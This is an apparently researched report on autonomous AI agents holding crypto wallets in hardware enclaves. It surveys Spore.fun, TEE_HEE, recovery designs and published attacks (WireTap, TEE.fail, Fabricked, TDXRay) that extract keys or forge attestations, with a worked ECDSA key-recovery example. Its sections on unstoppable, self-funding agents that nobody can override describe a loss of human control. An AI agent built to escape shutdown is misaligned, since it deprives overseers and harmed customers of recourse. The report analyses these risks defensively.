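Spore.fun, a later experiment by Marvin Tong and the team at Phala, shows how quickly repairs are needed. It launched in December 2024 under the rule that only AI may create AI. Each agent ran in an enclave, created its own X credentials there and issued a token to pay for its computing. If the token's total value reached $500,000, the agent could create "children" with slightly altered settings. If the token didn't reach that value in time, the agent was supposed to shut itself down and leave its remaining money to a common treasury.

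For *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) followed the project for four months and interviewed its developers. The original agent had 13 descendants over the next four generations. By May 18, 2025, only the original was still running, with about $114,000 in its wallet.

Automated traders had bought up the new agents' tokens as soon as they appeared, leaving little for anybody else. The developers hastily wrote a patch for the second generation and used a different launch method for the third. So people were still changing the agents' code, at least between generations. Hu and Rong do not establish whether the developers could also update a running agent, which anyone buying its token would have needed to know.

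Developers can make updates safer by publishing each new version some days before it takes effect. Depositors then have time to read it, or pay somebody to, and withdraw their money. Developers could also require several independent people to approve each version. Both measures delay urgent repairs, which gives thieves who are already using a flaw more time to steal.

### The case for excluding the operator

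Exclusion protects people who put money into an agent from an operator who might steal it. Such people arrived quickly after TEE_HEE launched. The makers introduced the agent at 4:11 p.m. California time, and by 4:45 p.m. a stranger had created a token named TEE. Phala reports that the token's total value reached $45 million. Phala's timeline puts this at noon that day, presumably an error for midnight, since the token didn't exist at noon.

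The makers said they had no connection with any token. Phala claims that the attestation makes it easy to verify that the agent had no link to this token. The attestation can help show that the agent's program did not create it. But it cannot rule out that one of the makers bought or created a token from an ordinary wallet, because the enclave does not control such wallets and exclusive ownership does not extend to them.

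Hu and colleagues report that some investors in such agents trust them because no human can manipulate them. But they caution that so-called trustless systems often just move trust to code, hardware or the people who govern the systems.

### The case against it

An honest operator may still have a faulty agent. Hu and colleagues argue that locking an agent in an enclave can increase the harm if the agent makes bad decisions or somebody hacks it, especially if nobody can switch it off. After the AIXBT theft, the team behind the agent paused the dashboard and moved the agent's keys. A team that had proved it could not touch the keys could not have moved them.

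TEE_HEE's makers could still unplug it. An agent that runs on a network of computers and pays its own bills is harder to shut down. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes the prospect of agents that sustain themselves in this way without human involvement, though most of today's agents still work for a user. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) points out that anybody can restart such an agent after its money runs out by sending it a little more, so waiting for a harmful agent to run out of money is not a reliable way to stop it.

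Locking the makers out also makes it harder to hold anybody responsible. In *Sovereign Agents*, Hu and Rong (2026) use the term "diffused accountability" when describing agents that nobody can override because of the infrastructure they run on. If one of these agents cheats a customer, its makers can say that they no longer control it. That is a poor excuse, since they chose to give up control, but there may be nobody who can return the customer's money.

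### Delayed and shared recovery

An operator can recover an agent's money without having constant access to it, for example through a timer like TEE_HEE's. Liquefaction similarly returns control of an asset to its owner after a fixed period, whether or not the borrower agrees. By contrast, Marlin's *X Account encumbrance with Twitter Agent Service* describes a later service that takes over an X account and leaves the original user unable to recover it.

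A fixed date suits a loan or an experiment, but a permanent agent needs a recovery method that works only when something has gone wrong. A smart-contract account can provide one. The enclave's key signs ordinary payments, and the contract gives other people limited powers in an emergency. These powers survive a hardware failure because the contract is on the blockchain.

Suppose the operator, a representative of the investors and an outside auditor each hold a recovery key. Any two of them can pause the agent's payments immediately. The same two can also move the money, but only after a public notice of 14 days. The table compares this with simpler arrangements:

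| Arrangement | If the hardware fails | If somebody hijacks the agent | If the operator is dishonest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery | The money is lost | The operator can only switch the agent off, which may strand the money | The operator cannot take the money directly |
| The enclave releases the key after seven days | The money is lost if the failure comes first | The operator must wait or switch the agent off | The operator can take the money after seven days |
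| The operator can withdraw after 14 days' notice | The operator recovers the money after 14 days | The hijacker has 14 days to spend it | Investors get 14 days' warning |
| Two of three people can pause at once and withdraw after 14 days | Two people recover the money after 14 days | Two people can stop the payments | The operator needs a second person's help, and investors get 14 days' warning |

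Pausing can be much easier than withdrawing, because a responsible owner needs to stop a hijacked agent within minutes but can wait two weeks to move the money. A dishonest operator gains little from a pause, though two holders could use repeated pauses to demand a ransom. The contract could limit this by ending each pause after a few days and requiring the third holder's agreement to extend it.

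A warning helps investors only if they can act on it. Investors who deposited money with the agent could withdraw it during the 14 days, if the contract allows withdrawals during a pause. Token buyers could only try to sell, probably at a much lower price once everybody had seen the notice.

All these protections fail if one person can rewrite the contract. The operator should therefore have no separate power to update it, and any change should need the same two approvals and 14 days' notice as a withdrawal.

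## WireTap and TEE.fail: reading enclave secrets from the memory bus

TEE_HEE's proof that its makers could not touch its wallet depended on Intel's hardware keeping both the agent's own key and the key that signs quotes secret. In September and October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published two attacks, WireTap and TEE.fail, that between them extracted both kinds of key from enclaves on ordinary servers. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, the researchers put a device between a server's processor and its memory and watched the encrypted traffic. This method requires physical access to the server, which an operator or host may have but a remote thief would not.

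### Encryption that repeats itself

A processor can hold only a small part of an enclave's data, so it keeps the rest in separate memory modules. Data travels between the processor and these modules over a set of wires called the memory bus. The processor encrypts data before sending it to memory and works on it unencrypted inside the chip (Intel, 2026). Someone who taps the wires sees only ciphertext, the scrambled form of the data.

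Intel's servers encrypt memory with AES-XTS, a standard method whose output depends on the data, a secret key and the memory address. The same data therefore produces different ciphertext at different addresses. But if the processor writes the same data to the same address twice under the same key, the ciphertext is identical. Cryptographers call this deterministic encryption.

Suppose an enclave keeps the answer to a yes-or-no question at one address and overwrites it for each customer. Someone watching the bus sees the ciphertexts 8F, 8F, 2C and 8F. They can't decrypt these without the encryption key, but they can tell that the third customer gave a different answer from the others. If the observer was the first customer and answered yes, they now know all four answers.

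Intel's older enclaves for personal computers didn't have this weakness, because their encryption changed with every write. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) reports that Intel discontinued them partly because of their performance. *TEE.fail*, a summary by Chuang, Seto and colleagues of their own attack, calls the server design a step back that Intel took to raise encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB.

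### How one signature gives away the key

A private key is a long random number, so an observer has no list of likely values to compare its ciphertext with. The observer has a better chance during signing, because the signing program breaks a secret number into small pieces, each with only a few possible values.

That secret is *k*, the one-time number in every ECDSA signature, which Roche recovered from a YubiKey by measuring how long a division took. With the arithmetic written out in full, the signature is

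*s* = *k*⁻¹ (*h* + *r* × *d*) mod *n*

where *d* is again the private key, *h* the message's hash, and *r* and *s* the signature. "Mod *n*" means the remainder after dividing by *n*, and *k*⁻¹ is the number that gives a remainder of 1 when multiplied by *k*. Anyone who learns *k* can rearrange the formula:

*d* = *r*⁻¹ (*s* × *k* − *h*) mod *n*

A small example uses *n* = 23, a private key of 7, *h* = 4, *r* = 9 and *k* = 5. (A real signer calculates *r* from *k*, but here it is given.) The signer works out 4 + 9 × 7 = 67, which leaves a remainder of 21 when divided by 23. The inverse of 5 is 14, because 5 × 14 = 70, which leaves 1. Multiplying 14 by 21 gives 294, which leaves 18, so *s* = 18.

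The attacker knows that *h* = 4, *r* = 9 and *s* = 18, and has learned that *k* = 5. They calculate *s* × *k* − *h* = 18 × 5 − 4 = 86, which leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 23. They then multiply 17 by the inverse of *r*, which is also 18, because 9 × 18 = 162 leaves 1 when divided by 23. This gives 18 × 17 = 306, which leaves 7, the private key.

With *n* = 23, the attacker could have tried every key. In practice, the numbers are about 256 bits long, so there are roughly 10⁷⁷ possible keys, far too many to try. But once the attacker knows *k*, a computer can calculate the key in a fraction of a second, even at this size.

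The attacker finds *k* by watching the program use it. Many signing programs process *k* a few bits at a time. With four bits at a time, a 256-bit *k* has 64 pieces, each with one of 16 values. The program first fills a table with a precalculated result for each value. Then, for each piece of *k*, it copies the matching result into working memory. Chuang and colleagues built a dictionary of the ciphertexts for the table's entries and matched each copy against it to recover *k* piece by piece. They got an Intel attestation key by watching only one signature.

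Careful programmers write signing code that takes the same time whatever the value of *k*. This protects against attacks like Roche's but did not help here, because the observer sees repeated data instead of measuring time. The researchers extracted signing keys from such code in OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, while it ran inside a protected AMD virtual machine.

When an agent pays in ether, anyone can get *h*, *r* and *s* for each payment from the public blockchain. A host who learns *k* for just one payment can calculate the wallet's private key and empty the account from another computer. The summary of TEE.fail doesn't describe a test on a cryptocurrency wallet, and a wallet's signing program may arrange its calculations differently from OpenSSL. If it does, an attacker would need a new dictionary, but the underlying encryption would be just as repetitive.

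### Equipment, time and access

According to Chuang and colleagues, earlier researchers had estimated that equipment for watching a memory bus cost about $170,000. Companies that relied on enclaves could therefore argue that only well-funded laboratories could carry out such attacks. The Georgia Tech and Purdue team lowered the cost by using second-hand electronics and an old measuring instrument designed for other purposes.

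| | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|
| Published | September 30, 2025 | October 28, 2025 |
| Memory type | DDR4 | DDR5, the newer standard |
| Enclaves attacked | Intel SGX | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| Processors affected | 3rd-generation Intel Xeon | 4th- and 5th-generation Intel Xeon, Intel Xeon 6, AMD Zen 5 |
| Equipment | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| Time | Under 45 minutes | About 15 minutes |

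SGX protects part of a program, while SEV-SNP and TDX protect a whole virtual machine. The table's list of Intel processors comes from Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025). The researchers ran their Intel tests for TEE.fail on the fifth generation. The times come from *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 survey by an engineer at Ritual, a company building a blockchain that uses enclaves. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) quotes a report that calls TEE.fail a three-minute attack. That shorter figure may cover only the last step, and all of these times presumably assume that the attacker has already built and tested the equipment. Any of them is short enough for an attacker to finish between two routine inspections.

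The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system. The TEE.fail device could monitor only one of the server's 16 or more memory channels, so the researchers altered the operating system to send the data they wanted through that channel. They also had to force the data out of the processor's internal storage and pause the enclave at the right moments. The server's owner already has the control needed to do this, but getting it would be a serious obstacle for an intruder with only physical access, such as a cleaner.

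Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built a third attack, Battering RAM, which changes the memory traffic instead of just watching it. Its device makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory, so the attacker can reach an enclave's data through an address the processor doesn't protect. According to Intel, this let the researchers read and write anything in SGX-protected memory. Intel's firmware checks for such duplicate addresses before it turns enclaves on, but Battering RAM creates them after that check, while the machine is running.

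Some newer Xeon processors have an optional mode that should help against Battering RAM. The processor uses a secret key to calculate a short check value, which it stores with each block of data so that it can detect altered or moved blocks. The check values take up space that the memory otherwise uses to correct errors, so the server becomes somewhat less reliable. The mode doesn't protect in the same way against WireTap or TEE.fail, because those attacks leave the data unchanged.

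### Forging a quote or taking the agent's key

The researchers used what they saw on the bus in two ways, which harm an agent's depositors differently:

| System | Result | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Secret, a blockchain for private data (test network) | The attackers joined as a trusted machine and received a secret that the network's machines share | Forged quote, with WireTap |
| Automata, which checks quotes on blockchains (test network) | A forged quote passed the check | Forged quote, with TEE.fail |
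| BuilderNet, which assembles Ethereum blocks (test machine) | The attackers got configuration secrets and could place their own trades ahead of users' trades | Forged quote, with TEE.fail |
| Applications on Dstack with Nvidia graphics chips | The applications passed attestation while running with no protection | Forged quote, with TEE.fail |
| A Secret machine's enclave | The attackers took the machine's own key and used it to get the network's master key | Direct extraction, with TEE.fail |
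| OpenSSL in an AMD virtual machine | The attackers took signing keys | Direct extraction, with TEE.fail |

To forge a quote, an attacker needs the Intel-certified key that a processor uses to authenticate its quotes. Chuang and colleagues extracted this key from a machine that Intel's checks rated "UpToDate", the best rating. They could then sign a quote for any program, running on any computer, without an enclave. According to the Ritual survey, one of their forged quotes contained nonsensical code measurements and still got the top rating.

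A dishonest operator can use a forged quote to trick people or other machines into handing over secrets or money. For example, the operator could run a copy of an agent on an unprotected server, keep the wallet key, and publish a forged quote containing the hash of the agent's public code. A depositor who rebuilds the code, compares the hashes and follows the signatures back to Intel would find nothing wrong.

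This directly affects agents like TEE_HEE, which ran on Phala's Dstack software. The researchers say a stolen Intel key breaks the guarantees of every application that relies on Dstack. They also presented the attestation of an Nvidia chip in another computer as if it came from their own machine. An operator could use the same trick to falsely claim that an agent's language model ran on protected hardware. TEE_HEE ran a year before anyone published these attacks, and neither attack is evidence that its makers cheated.

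An attacker can take an application's own key without forging a quote. Each of Secret's validators, the computers that help run the network, keeps the same master key in an enclave. The researchers watched one machine's enclave use its private key, worked out that key, and used it to obtain the master key. They never attacked Intel's quote-signing software, and the enclave was genuine and running the right program. Cancelling stolen attestation keys or detecting every forged quote would therefore not have prevented the attack.

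An operator who has physical possession of an agent's server could do the same to the agent's wallet. The agent would keep making proper payments until the operator decided to take the money, and the theft would look like any other valid transaction.

### What the manufacturers protect against

The chipmakers did not dispute the results. Intel responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by citing a 2021 paper in which it had already said that its memory encryption does not protect against such attacks. It did not plan to issue a CVE, the standard public record of a security flaw, and it repeated its position after TEE.fail. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also says the company plans no mitigations, because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel has also said that a microcode update, the usual way to correct a processor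 after sale, cannot change how the memory encryption works, so the servers will remain vulnerable for as long as people use them.

Flashbots, which develops BuilderNet, said the researchers had tested a non-production machine in a laboratory. Real BuilderNet operators have to use approved cloud companies, and the network checks their internet addresses as well as their quotes. This is a good answer for BuilderNet's current users. It also supports the researchers' main point, because BuilderNet relies on its rules about where the machines run to prevent this attack, which the quotes alone would not prevent.

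Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks from what their enclaves are designed to stop, and whether that matters depends on whom the enclave is supposed to keep out. A company that rents a server from a large cloud provider mainly fears software intruders and other customers, who cannot open the machine, so physical attacks add little to its risk. People who deposit money with an agent may fear its operator, and if the operator owns the server, physical attacks are what they most need to rule out. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about decentralised finance, where people who do not trust each other rely on enclaves to protect valuable assets and cannot see who holds the hardware.

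The same operator would be much less dangerous on a rented server. Large data centres have guards, biometric checks and constant surveillance, so an operator who rents a machine there normally never touches it. An employee with access to the servers could still attempt the attack, and a government could serve the cloud company with a secret legal order. The Ritual survey describes such an order as a quieter threat than somebody installing a device. Encryption inside an enclave should make these orders less useful, but the cloud company controls the network and much of the software around the enclave.

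These findings change little for Coinbase's wallets, which run in Nitro enclaves, because customers already had to trust AWS's isolation and the physical security of its data centers. According to the survey, Nitro would not stop an AWS insider with physical access.

### Which processor, and in whose building?

A standard quote identifies the code and confirms that the processor is genuine, but it doesn't show where the processor is. A depositor also needs a custody endorsement, which is a signed or witnessed statement of who physically controls the processor.

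This can work even against somebody who has stolen an attestation key. Each processor has its own identity number, and the maker's certificates tie the processor's attestation key to that number. An attacker with a server at home can take its key and forge quotes, but Sakurai explains that those quotes can still be traced to that server's number. A depositor who accepts only processors known to be in guarded buildings will reject the forged quotes.

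An attacker who has a server first could extract its key, sell the server to a respectable host, and use the stolen key to forge quotes that appear to come from the host's building. A host should therefore buy from suppliers it trusts and reset each Intel machine before endorsing it. The reset gives the machine a new identity for the host to endorse, while the stolen key stays tied to the old one.

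Many networks have restricted who can join. The WireTap researchers advised networks not to trust machines run by arbitrary parties on the basis of a quote alone. According to the Ritual survey, every network that published a response to the attacks either already had extra admission checks or added some. Secret lets machines on Microsoft's Azure cloud join without individual approval, while other machines must be on an approved list or be voted in. Such rules need no new hardware, but whoever keeps the list can exclude honest people or let in a dishonest friend. The rules also do little to protect a single agent with no network, because its operator would be keeping the list.

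### Statements signed by the cloud company

A cloud company can vouch for its own machines. AWS does this by signing every Nitro quote. Azure adds a chain of certificates showing that a virtual machine runs in Microsoft's cloud. AMD lets registered cloud companies sign quotes with a key that identifies the company, though Sakurai doubts that other organisations can get such a key.

In spring 2026, Google had no such signature for its ordinary protected virtual machines. It published the start-up software for these machines, and the Ritual engineer pointed out that he could run it on a server in his basement and get a quote that looked the same. Google was reportedly working on a way to tie quotes to its own machines. It already signed statements for a separate service, Confidential Space, but that runs only applications packaged in containers.

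Rezabek and colleagues, most of whom work at Flashbots, designed a method for cloud machines whose quotes lack an endorsement. Their method adds a second statement from a TPM security chip, or a software version of one, that the cloud company has certified. An attacker might combine an enclave quote from a server at home with a TPM statement from a rented cloud machine. To prevent this, the method compares the two records of the software that started on the machine and ties both to the same computer.

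The researchers built a working version of the method on Intel servers at Google, but AMD's quotes lack one of the records it needs. The method also takes longer than checking a processor's number. Sakurai cites about 300 milliseconds for a statement from a virtual TPM and 550 for one from a physical chip. TPMs have had security flaws too, so the extra chip adds another possible point of failure.

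Rezabek and colleagues assume that a cloud company won't attack its own servers, because the damage to its reputation would cost more than it could steal. That is reasonable for the company as a whole, but an employee who secretly takes $5 million from an agent's wallet doesn't bear the company's loss. The argument therefore depends on the company supervising its staff.

### Intel's ownership certificates

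Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement lets smaller hosts make a similar statement. The owner of a server signs a certificate that links the machine's identity number to the owner's name, usually a web domain. A customer's software checks whether that number matches the one in the quote. If it does, and the customer trusts whoever signed the certificate, the customer knows who owns the machine.

Three Intel employees, Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), state that limit in their draft standard, *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*. An endorsement is only as trustworthy as its signer, and Intel doesn't sign it. The signer and the owner can also be different organisations. Anybody can create a signing key and claim to own a server, so customers have to decide in advance whose signatures to accept.

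The endorsement also names the server's owner but doesn't show whether the building is secure. A company that keeps servers in an unlocked office could truthfully sign one. If an agent's operator owns the server, an endorsement signed by that operator confirms that the operator has access to the machine, which is what worries depositors. They need an endorsement from an independent host that doesn't give the operator access.

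The draft has no way to cancel an individual endorsement, and endorsements last five years by default in Intel's software. If a host endorses a server and sells it two years later without resetting it, the buyer could attack the machine and still present the host's endorsement for another three years. The host could cancel the certificate it used for signing, but that might also invalidate the endorsements of many other machines. Bronk and colleagues recommend short lifetimes and a factory reset whenever a machine changes hands. The host should do the reset before the sale, because a dishonest buyer has good reason to skip it.

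Intel's software arrived gradually in 2026. In the spring, the Ritual survey criticized Intel for publishing the idea but not the tools. Benny_Intel, a moderator on Intel's forum, explained in the post *Platform Ownership Endorsements* that the first release could only extract identity numbers from a server's records. By September, Sakurai reported that Intel was shipping the system as part of its standard attestation software. The system works only with Intel's enclaves, and Sakurai names no host that was already issuing endorsements to customers.

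Sakurai's own proposal, TEE Anchor, uses ordinary web-style certificates and covers AMD and Arm processors too. Any organisation can endorse its machines and publish a list of cancelled endorsements, which would deal with the server sold without a reset. Checking an endorsement added about 5 milliseconds on Intel hardware. TEE Anchor is still a prototype, and its Arm tests used an emulator because the hardware wasn't available. Like Intel's system, it assumes that the endorsing organisation guards its machines properly.

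### Proof of Cloud and open hardware

Proof of Cloud is also the name of an alliance that several blockchain projects, including Secret and Nillion, joined after the attacks. Its members keep their own record of which processors are in which locations instead of relying on the host's claims, and a new entry needs a majority vote. This could suit a host that refuses to sign endorsements or whose signature nobody recognises.

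The alliance planned three levels of checking. At the first, people visit to confirm that a particular host controls a particular processor. The second would use the TPM method, and the third would monitor machines continuously. Only the first was in use in spring 2026. Inspecting every processor in person is slow, and a visit proves only where the machine was that day, since the host could move it afterwards. Members could also collude, although a majority would have to agree to a false entry.

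According to the Ritual survey, customers had no public way to search the list in the spring. By September, Sakurai was describing software that fetches lists of approved and cancelled processors from a central database, so the project had apparently advanced. Whoever runs that database could leave out a cancellation, unless customers can check its records against other members' copies.

The only complete remedy would be hardware whose owner can't extract its secrets. Tamper-responding modules already provide this, but they usually can't run an entire agent. Flashbots launched the Trustless TEE Initiative to develop open designs that outsiders could inspect and that would protect against both physical attacks and tampering during manufacture. One part, a signing chip that rebuilds its key from its own tiny physical irregularities, is a four-year programme. Another, a complete new enclave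 design, still needed a feasibility study, according to the Ritual survey. Agent operators can't rely on either yet.

| Remedy | State by September 2026 | Whom the user has to trust, besides the chipmaker |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted admission | In use on several networks | Whoever approves new machines, and the hosts they approve |
| Custody signed by a large cloud company | Available from AWS and Azure; partial at Google in the spring | The cloud company, its staff and the governments it answers to |
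| TPM method | Working research version on Intel servers | The cloud company and the maker of the TPM |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement | Intel ships the software; hosts have to choose to use it | The signer, and the owner's physical security |
| TEE Anchor | Research prototype | The endorsing organisation's physical security |
| Proof of Cloud alliance | Inspections by people in use; higher levels not running in the spring | A majority of the members, and the hosts between inspections |
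| Open hardware | Research, years from production | The designers, the factory and the people who inspect the chips, in place of today's chipmaker |

### If the cloud has to be trusted anyway

A reader of the Ritual survey asked whether its advice amounted to trusting Google, Microsoft and Amazon because enclaves don't work. The author replied that enclaves fail when the attacker has physical access to the machine, and that keeping the machine in a data centre guards against this. He conceded that it doesn't protect against governments with power over the cloud company.

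The answer is sound for an agent whose depositors fear its operator. Without an enclave, an operator who rents a cloud server can log in and copy the wallet key. An enclave stops the operator from reading the key through software, and the cloud company keeps the operator from reaching the machine to attach a device. But this works only if depositors can confirm where the agent is running, and an ordinary quote from Intel or AMD doesn't show that.

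When several hosts run copies of an agent that must all produce the same answer, one honest host can expose a dishonest one. But the copies don't make the agent's wallet key safer if each holds the complete key, because a thief can choose the host with the weakest security. Secret's shared master key had this problem, since compromising one machine was enough to reveal it.

With a two-of-three threshold signature, somebody with physical access to one server gets only one share, which can't sign anything on its own. The hosts should be separate companies, preferably in different countries, so that one employee or one court order can't reach two shares. The enclaves should also create their shares without ever putting the whole key on one machine, where an attacker could read it during setup.

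## Fabricked and the Intel TDX flaws: attacks by the host in software

A host can sometimes attack a protected virtual machine without attaching a device to the memory bus. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich published Fabricked, an attack that used only altered software to read the memory of protected virtual machines on an AMD server and forge their attestations. Two months earlier, Google had reported a flaw that gave a host full control of a virtual machine under Intel TDX. Manufacturers can usually correct such flaws with an update, which they cannot do for WireTap or TEE.fail. However, an update does not protect an agent's wallet if the host has already copied its key.

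### How a host misdirected AMD's security processor

AMD builds each server processor from several smaller chips, and the Infinity Fabric carries data between them. The fabric's routing rules determine whether a request for an address goes to memory or to a device such as a network card. The device rules depend on the motherboard, so the motherboard's firmware writes them each time the server starts. The host can replace that firmware, so AMD treats it as untrusted. A small separate processor, the Platform Security Processor (PSP), runs only AMD's code and sets up the protection for virtual machines.

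That protection relies on a table in memory that records who may access each 4-kilobyte page. The PSP fills in the table when the server turns on SEV-SNP, AMD's enclave technology. Until then, the host can write freely to the memory that holds the table.

*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) describes two faults that together let a host stop the PSP from filling in the table. The first is that the PSP turns on SEV-SNP without checking that the routing rules are locked. The start-up firmware is supposed to ask the PSP to lock them before the operating system loads, but the researchers removed this request and a second one that announces the end of start-up. The second fault is that the fabric checks the device rules first when the PSP writes to memory. The researchers added a device rule that covered the table's addresses but led to no device, so the fabric discarded the PSP's writes.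 The server still reported that SEV-SNP had started normally, and the table still contained whatever the host had put there.

Some entries in the table protect the table itself. If the host set those entries beforehand, it could keep editing the table after protection was turned on.

### Reading memory and forging a quote

SEV-SNP has a debug mode, in which the host can ask the PSP to decrypt a virtual machine's memory. A customer can see from the attestation whether debug mode is on, so the researchers turned it on after the attestation. The setting is one bit in an encrypted record that the PSP keeps for each virtual machine. They could not read the record, but they could overwrite part of it with arbitrary ciphertext, which decrypts to effectively random bits. Each attempt therefore had a 50% chance of turning debug mode on. Over 1,006 trials, the attack took an average of 1.97 attempts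 and about 1.6 milliseconds. The virtual machine cannot detect the attempts, and once debug mode is on, the host can read all of the virtual machine's memory, including an agent's wallet key.

The same record contains the hash of the software that the virtual machine started with. The researchers started an honest virtual machine and copied its encrypted hash, then started an altered one and pasted the copy over its hash. This worked every time because the PSP uses the same key for these records until the server restarts. The PSP then signed a quote with the wrong hash, so the researchers didn't need a stolen signing key, which TEE.fail relies on. A dishonest operator could use such a quote to deceive depositors in the same way.

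The attacker has to control both the hypervisor and the start-up firmware. A cloud company controls both, as does an operator who owns the server, but an operator who rents a virtual machine controls neither.

### What AMD patched

Schlüter and colleagues tested one processor, an EPYC 9135 from AMD's Zen 5 generation, because they had no suitable motherboard for older ones. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), the company's advisory, describes the flaw as affecting "some Zen 5-based products" but lists fixes for two earlier generations as well:

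| Server processors | Generation | AMD released the fix | Minimum SNP firmware version in a quote |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPYC 7003 | Zen 3 | December 2, 2025 | 29, with an extra field showing the fix |
| EPYC 8004 and 9004 | Zen 4 | December 15, 2025 | 28 |
| EPYC 9005 | Zen 5 | November 26, 2025 | 5 |

Owners should assume that all of these processors need the update. The update comes from the server's manufacturer, so it may have reached owners after the dates in the table.

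AMD rates the flaw's severity at 5.9 out of 10, counting only the risk that somebody alters data. That rating is too low for a wallet, because the researchers could read everything in memory. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* describe the flaw as a risk to confidentiality too.

According to the advisory, the flaw arose because the PSP's firmware did not check for the lock, so the patch presumably adds that check. The researchers had proposed this remedy and one other, which was to make the fabric follow the memory rules for the PSP's writes, as it already does for the main processor cores. AMD does not mention making the second change, and the researchers could not tell whether it would require new chips. If the routing order is still the same, another way of changing the device rules could revive the attack. The same group has already found a related method. In *BREAKFAST*, Giersfeld,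 Schlüter and Shinde (2026) moved the addresses of the processor's internal devices, which made the PSP write values that the attacker chose.

Intel processors also have to check what the start-up firmware has configured. Schlüter and colleagues could not test those checks because Intel keeps the code secret and does not document it.

### Google's review of Intel TDX

Google had more access to Intel's code, though not to that part of it. In mid-2025, its engineers worked with Intel to examine version 1.5 of the TDX module, the Intel software that separates protected virtual machines from the host. This version had 34,862 more lines of code than version 1.0. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on the features added since version 1.0. One is live migration, which moves a running virtual machine to another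 server with only a brief pause. The host carries the machine's encrypted memory between servers, so the module has to stop the host from reading or altering it, or from running both copies at once.

The engineers read the source code with help from Google's Gemini models and wrote tools to test attacks on a real TDX server. Automated code-checking programs found little. The engineers did not examine attacks that watch a program's memory access patterns or the software that signs quotes.

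They found one flaw that let a host take over a protected virtual machine completely and four that leaked the module's confidential memory. Intel (2026) rates the first as high severity, at 8.4 out of 10, and the other four as medium, at 5.6. It describes the first as a race condition, an error that depends on the timing of two operations. For example, a program might check that a setting is safe just before another operation changes it. Intel had fixed all five by the time the report appeared in February 2026, and Google found no evidence that anyone had used them against its customers.

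On August 11, Intel (2026) disclosed three more flaws in the TDX module, all found by its own staff. The worst scored 7.0 and could expose or alter protected data. The flaws affected versions up to 1.5.28 and 2.0.16, including those that had fixed Google's findings, so a server fully patched in February needed another update six months later. Intel published other TDX advisories the same day, including one (2026) for a high-severity flaw in how Xeon 6 processors handle overlapping areas of protected memory. Google Cloud warned that the August flaws it had patched could let a host bypass attestation checks or decrypt a customer's memory.

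Flashbots' *TDX Security Update 2026.08.11* (2026) lists four of Intel's disclosures as related to Flashbots' systems. Flashbots does not use the software behind two of them, and it had already dealt with the other two by installing new microcode and version 1.5.25 of the module. The list omits the advisory on the three module flaws, although 1.5.25 is among the affected versions. Those flaws may not matter in Flashbots' setup, but Flashbots does not explain the omission in its notice. Readers who rely on notices like this can catch such omissions by comparing the version numbers with Intel's own list.

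Flashbots also said the flaws did not affect BuilderNet, because nobody untrusted has privileged access to its machines, but that it would patch the hosts anyway.

### TDXRay: watching which memory a program uses

A host can learn secrets from a virtual machine even if the enclave's access rules work correctly. In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) recorded which parts of memory a program used under Intel TDX, without reading the contents. The host temporarily blocks the virtual machine's memory pages. When the program tries to use a blocked page, it stops, and the host sees which page it was. The host then checks the processor's cache, a small store of recently used data, to find which 64-byte piece of the page the program used. All three generations of Intel server processor they tested were vulnerable.

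In the first test, the researchers recovered the secret key from an old implementation of AES encryption, in which the key determines which entries the program looks up in a table. They also reconstructed prompts that users sent to two language models, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. Before the model runs, a program called a tokenizer looks up each word or part of a word in a large table and replaces it with a number. The table's layout is public, so the locations the program reads reveal the words. The lookup happens on the main processor, so a protected graphics chip does not prevent the leak.

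An agent's prompts should never contain its wallet key, but they often contain its trading plans. A host who reads that an agent is about to buy a token could buy it first and sell it to the agent at a higher price.

The researchers wrote a tokenizer whose memory accesses look the same for every prompt, and it slowed the model only modestly. Programmers protect signatures in a similar way with constant-time code, which takes the same steps and reads the same addresses whatever the secret number is. Suppose a signing program has a table of four results, 5, 9, 12 and 3, and the next piece of the one-time number *k* calls for the third. An ordinary program reads only that entry, and the host sees where it looked. A constant-time program reads all four and calculates

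0 × 5 + 0 × 9 + 1 × 12 + 0 × 3 = 12

If the program needed the second entry, it would make the same four reads and multiply the 9 by 1 instead. The extra work is small for a single signature. The program must also run every step even when part of *k* is zero, because the host could notice a missing one. An attacker who learns only a few bits of *k* in each of many signatures can calculate the private key.

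Constant-time code should work better here than it did against TEE.fail, because TDXRay reveals memory addresses but not their contents. However, Hornetz and colleagues tested the attack on AES and prompts, not on a wallet's signing program. An operator should use a well-reviewed signing library that promises constant-time operation rather than write a new one.

### A key service that ignored the evidence

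The software around an enclave can leak a key even when the processor works correctly. In May and June 2025, two consultants audited Dstack, Phala's software for running agents and other programs in enclaves. zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack* (2025) describes a weakness in the key service that came with the default test setup.

A Dstack virtual machine requests its secrets, including a signing key and its disk encryption key, from the key service when it starts. The machine's quote includes a hash of its settings file, which names the programs to run. A properly configured key service releases the secrets only if someone has approved that hash. The default key service gave the same secrets to any later version without this check.

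The settings file can also contain a script that runs before the agent and has full control of the virtual machine. A dishonest host could start the agent once, add a script that sends out the secrets, and restart the machine. The new quote would correctly show that the settings had changed, but the key service would release the secrets anyway.

zkSecurity rated this a medium-severity problem. Operators who had set up a contract to approve updates were not exposed, but somebody who followed the public instructions and put real money in the agent's wallet would have been. The auditors recommended requiring approval by default or giving clear guidance. Phala responded by expanding the documentation, so the audit records a warning and not a change to the default. An operator who uses Dstack should confirm that the key service refuses an unapproved version by trying to start one.

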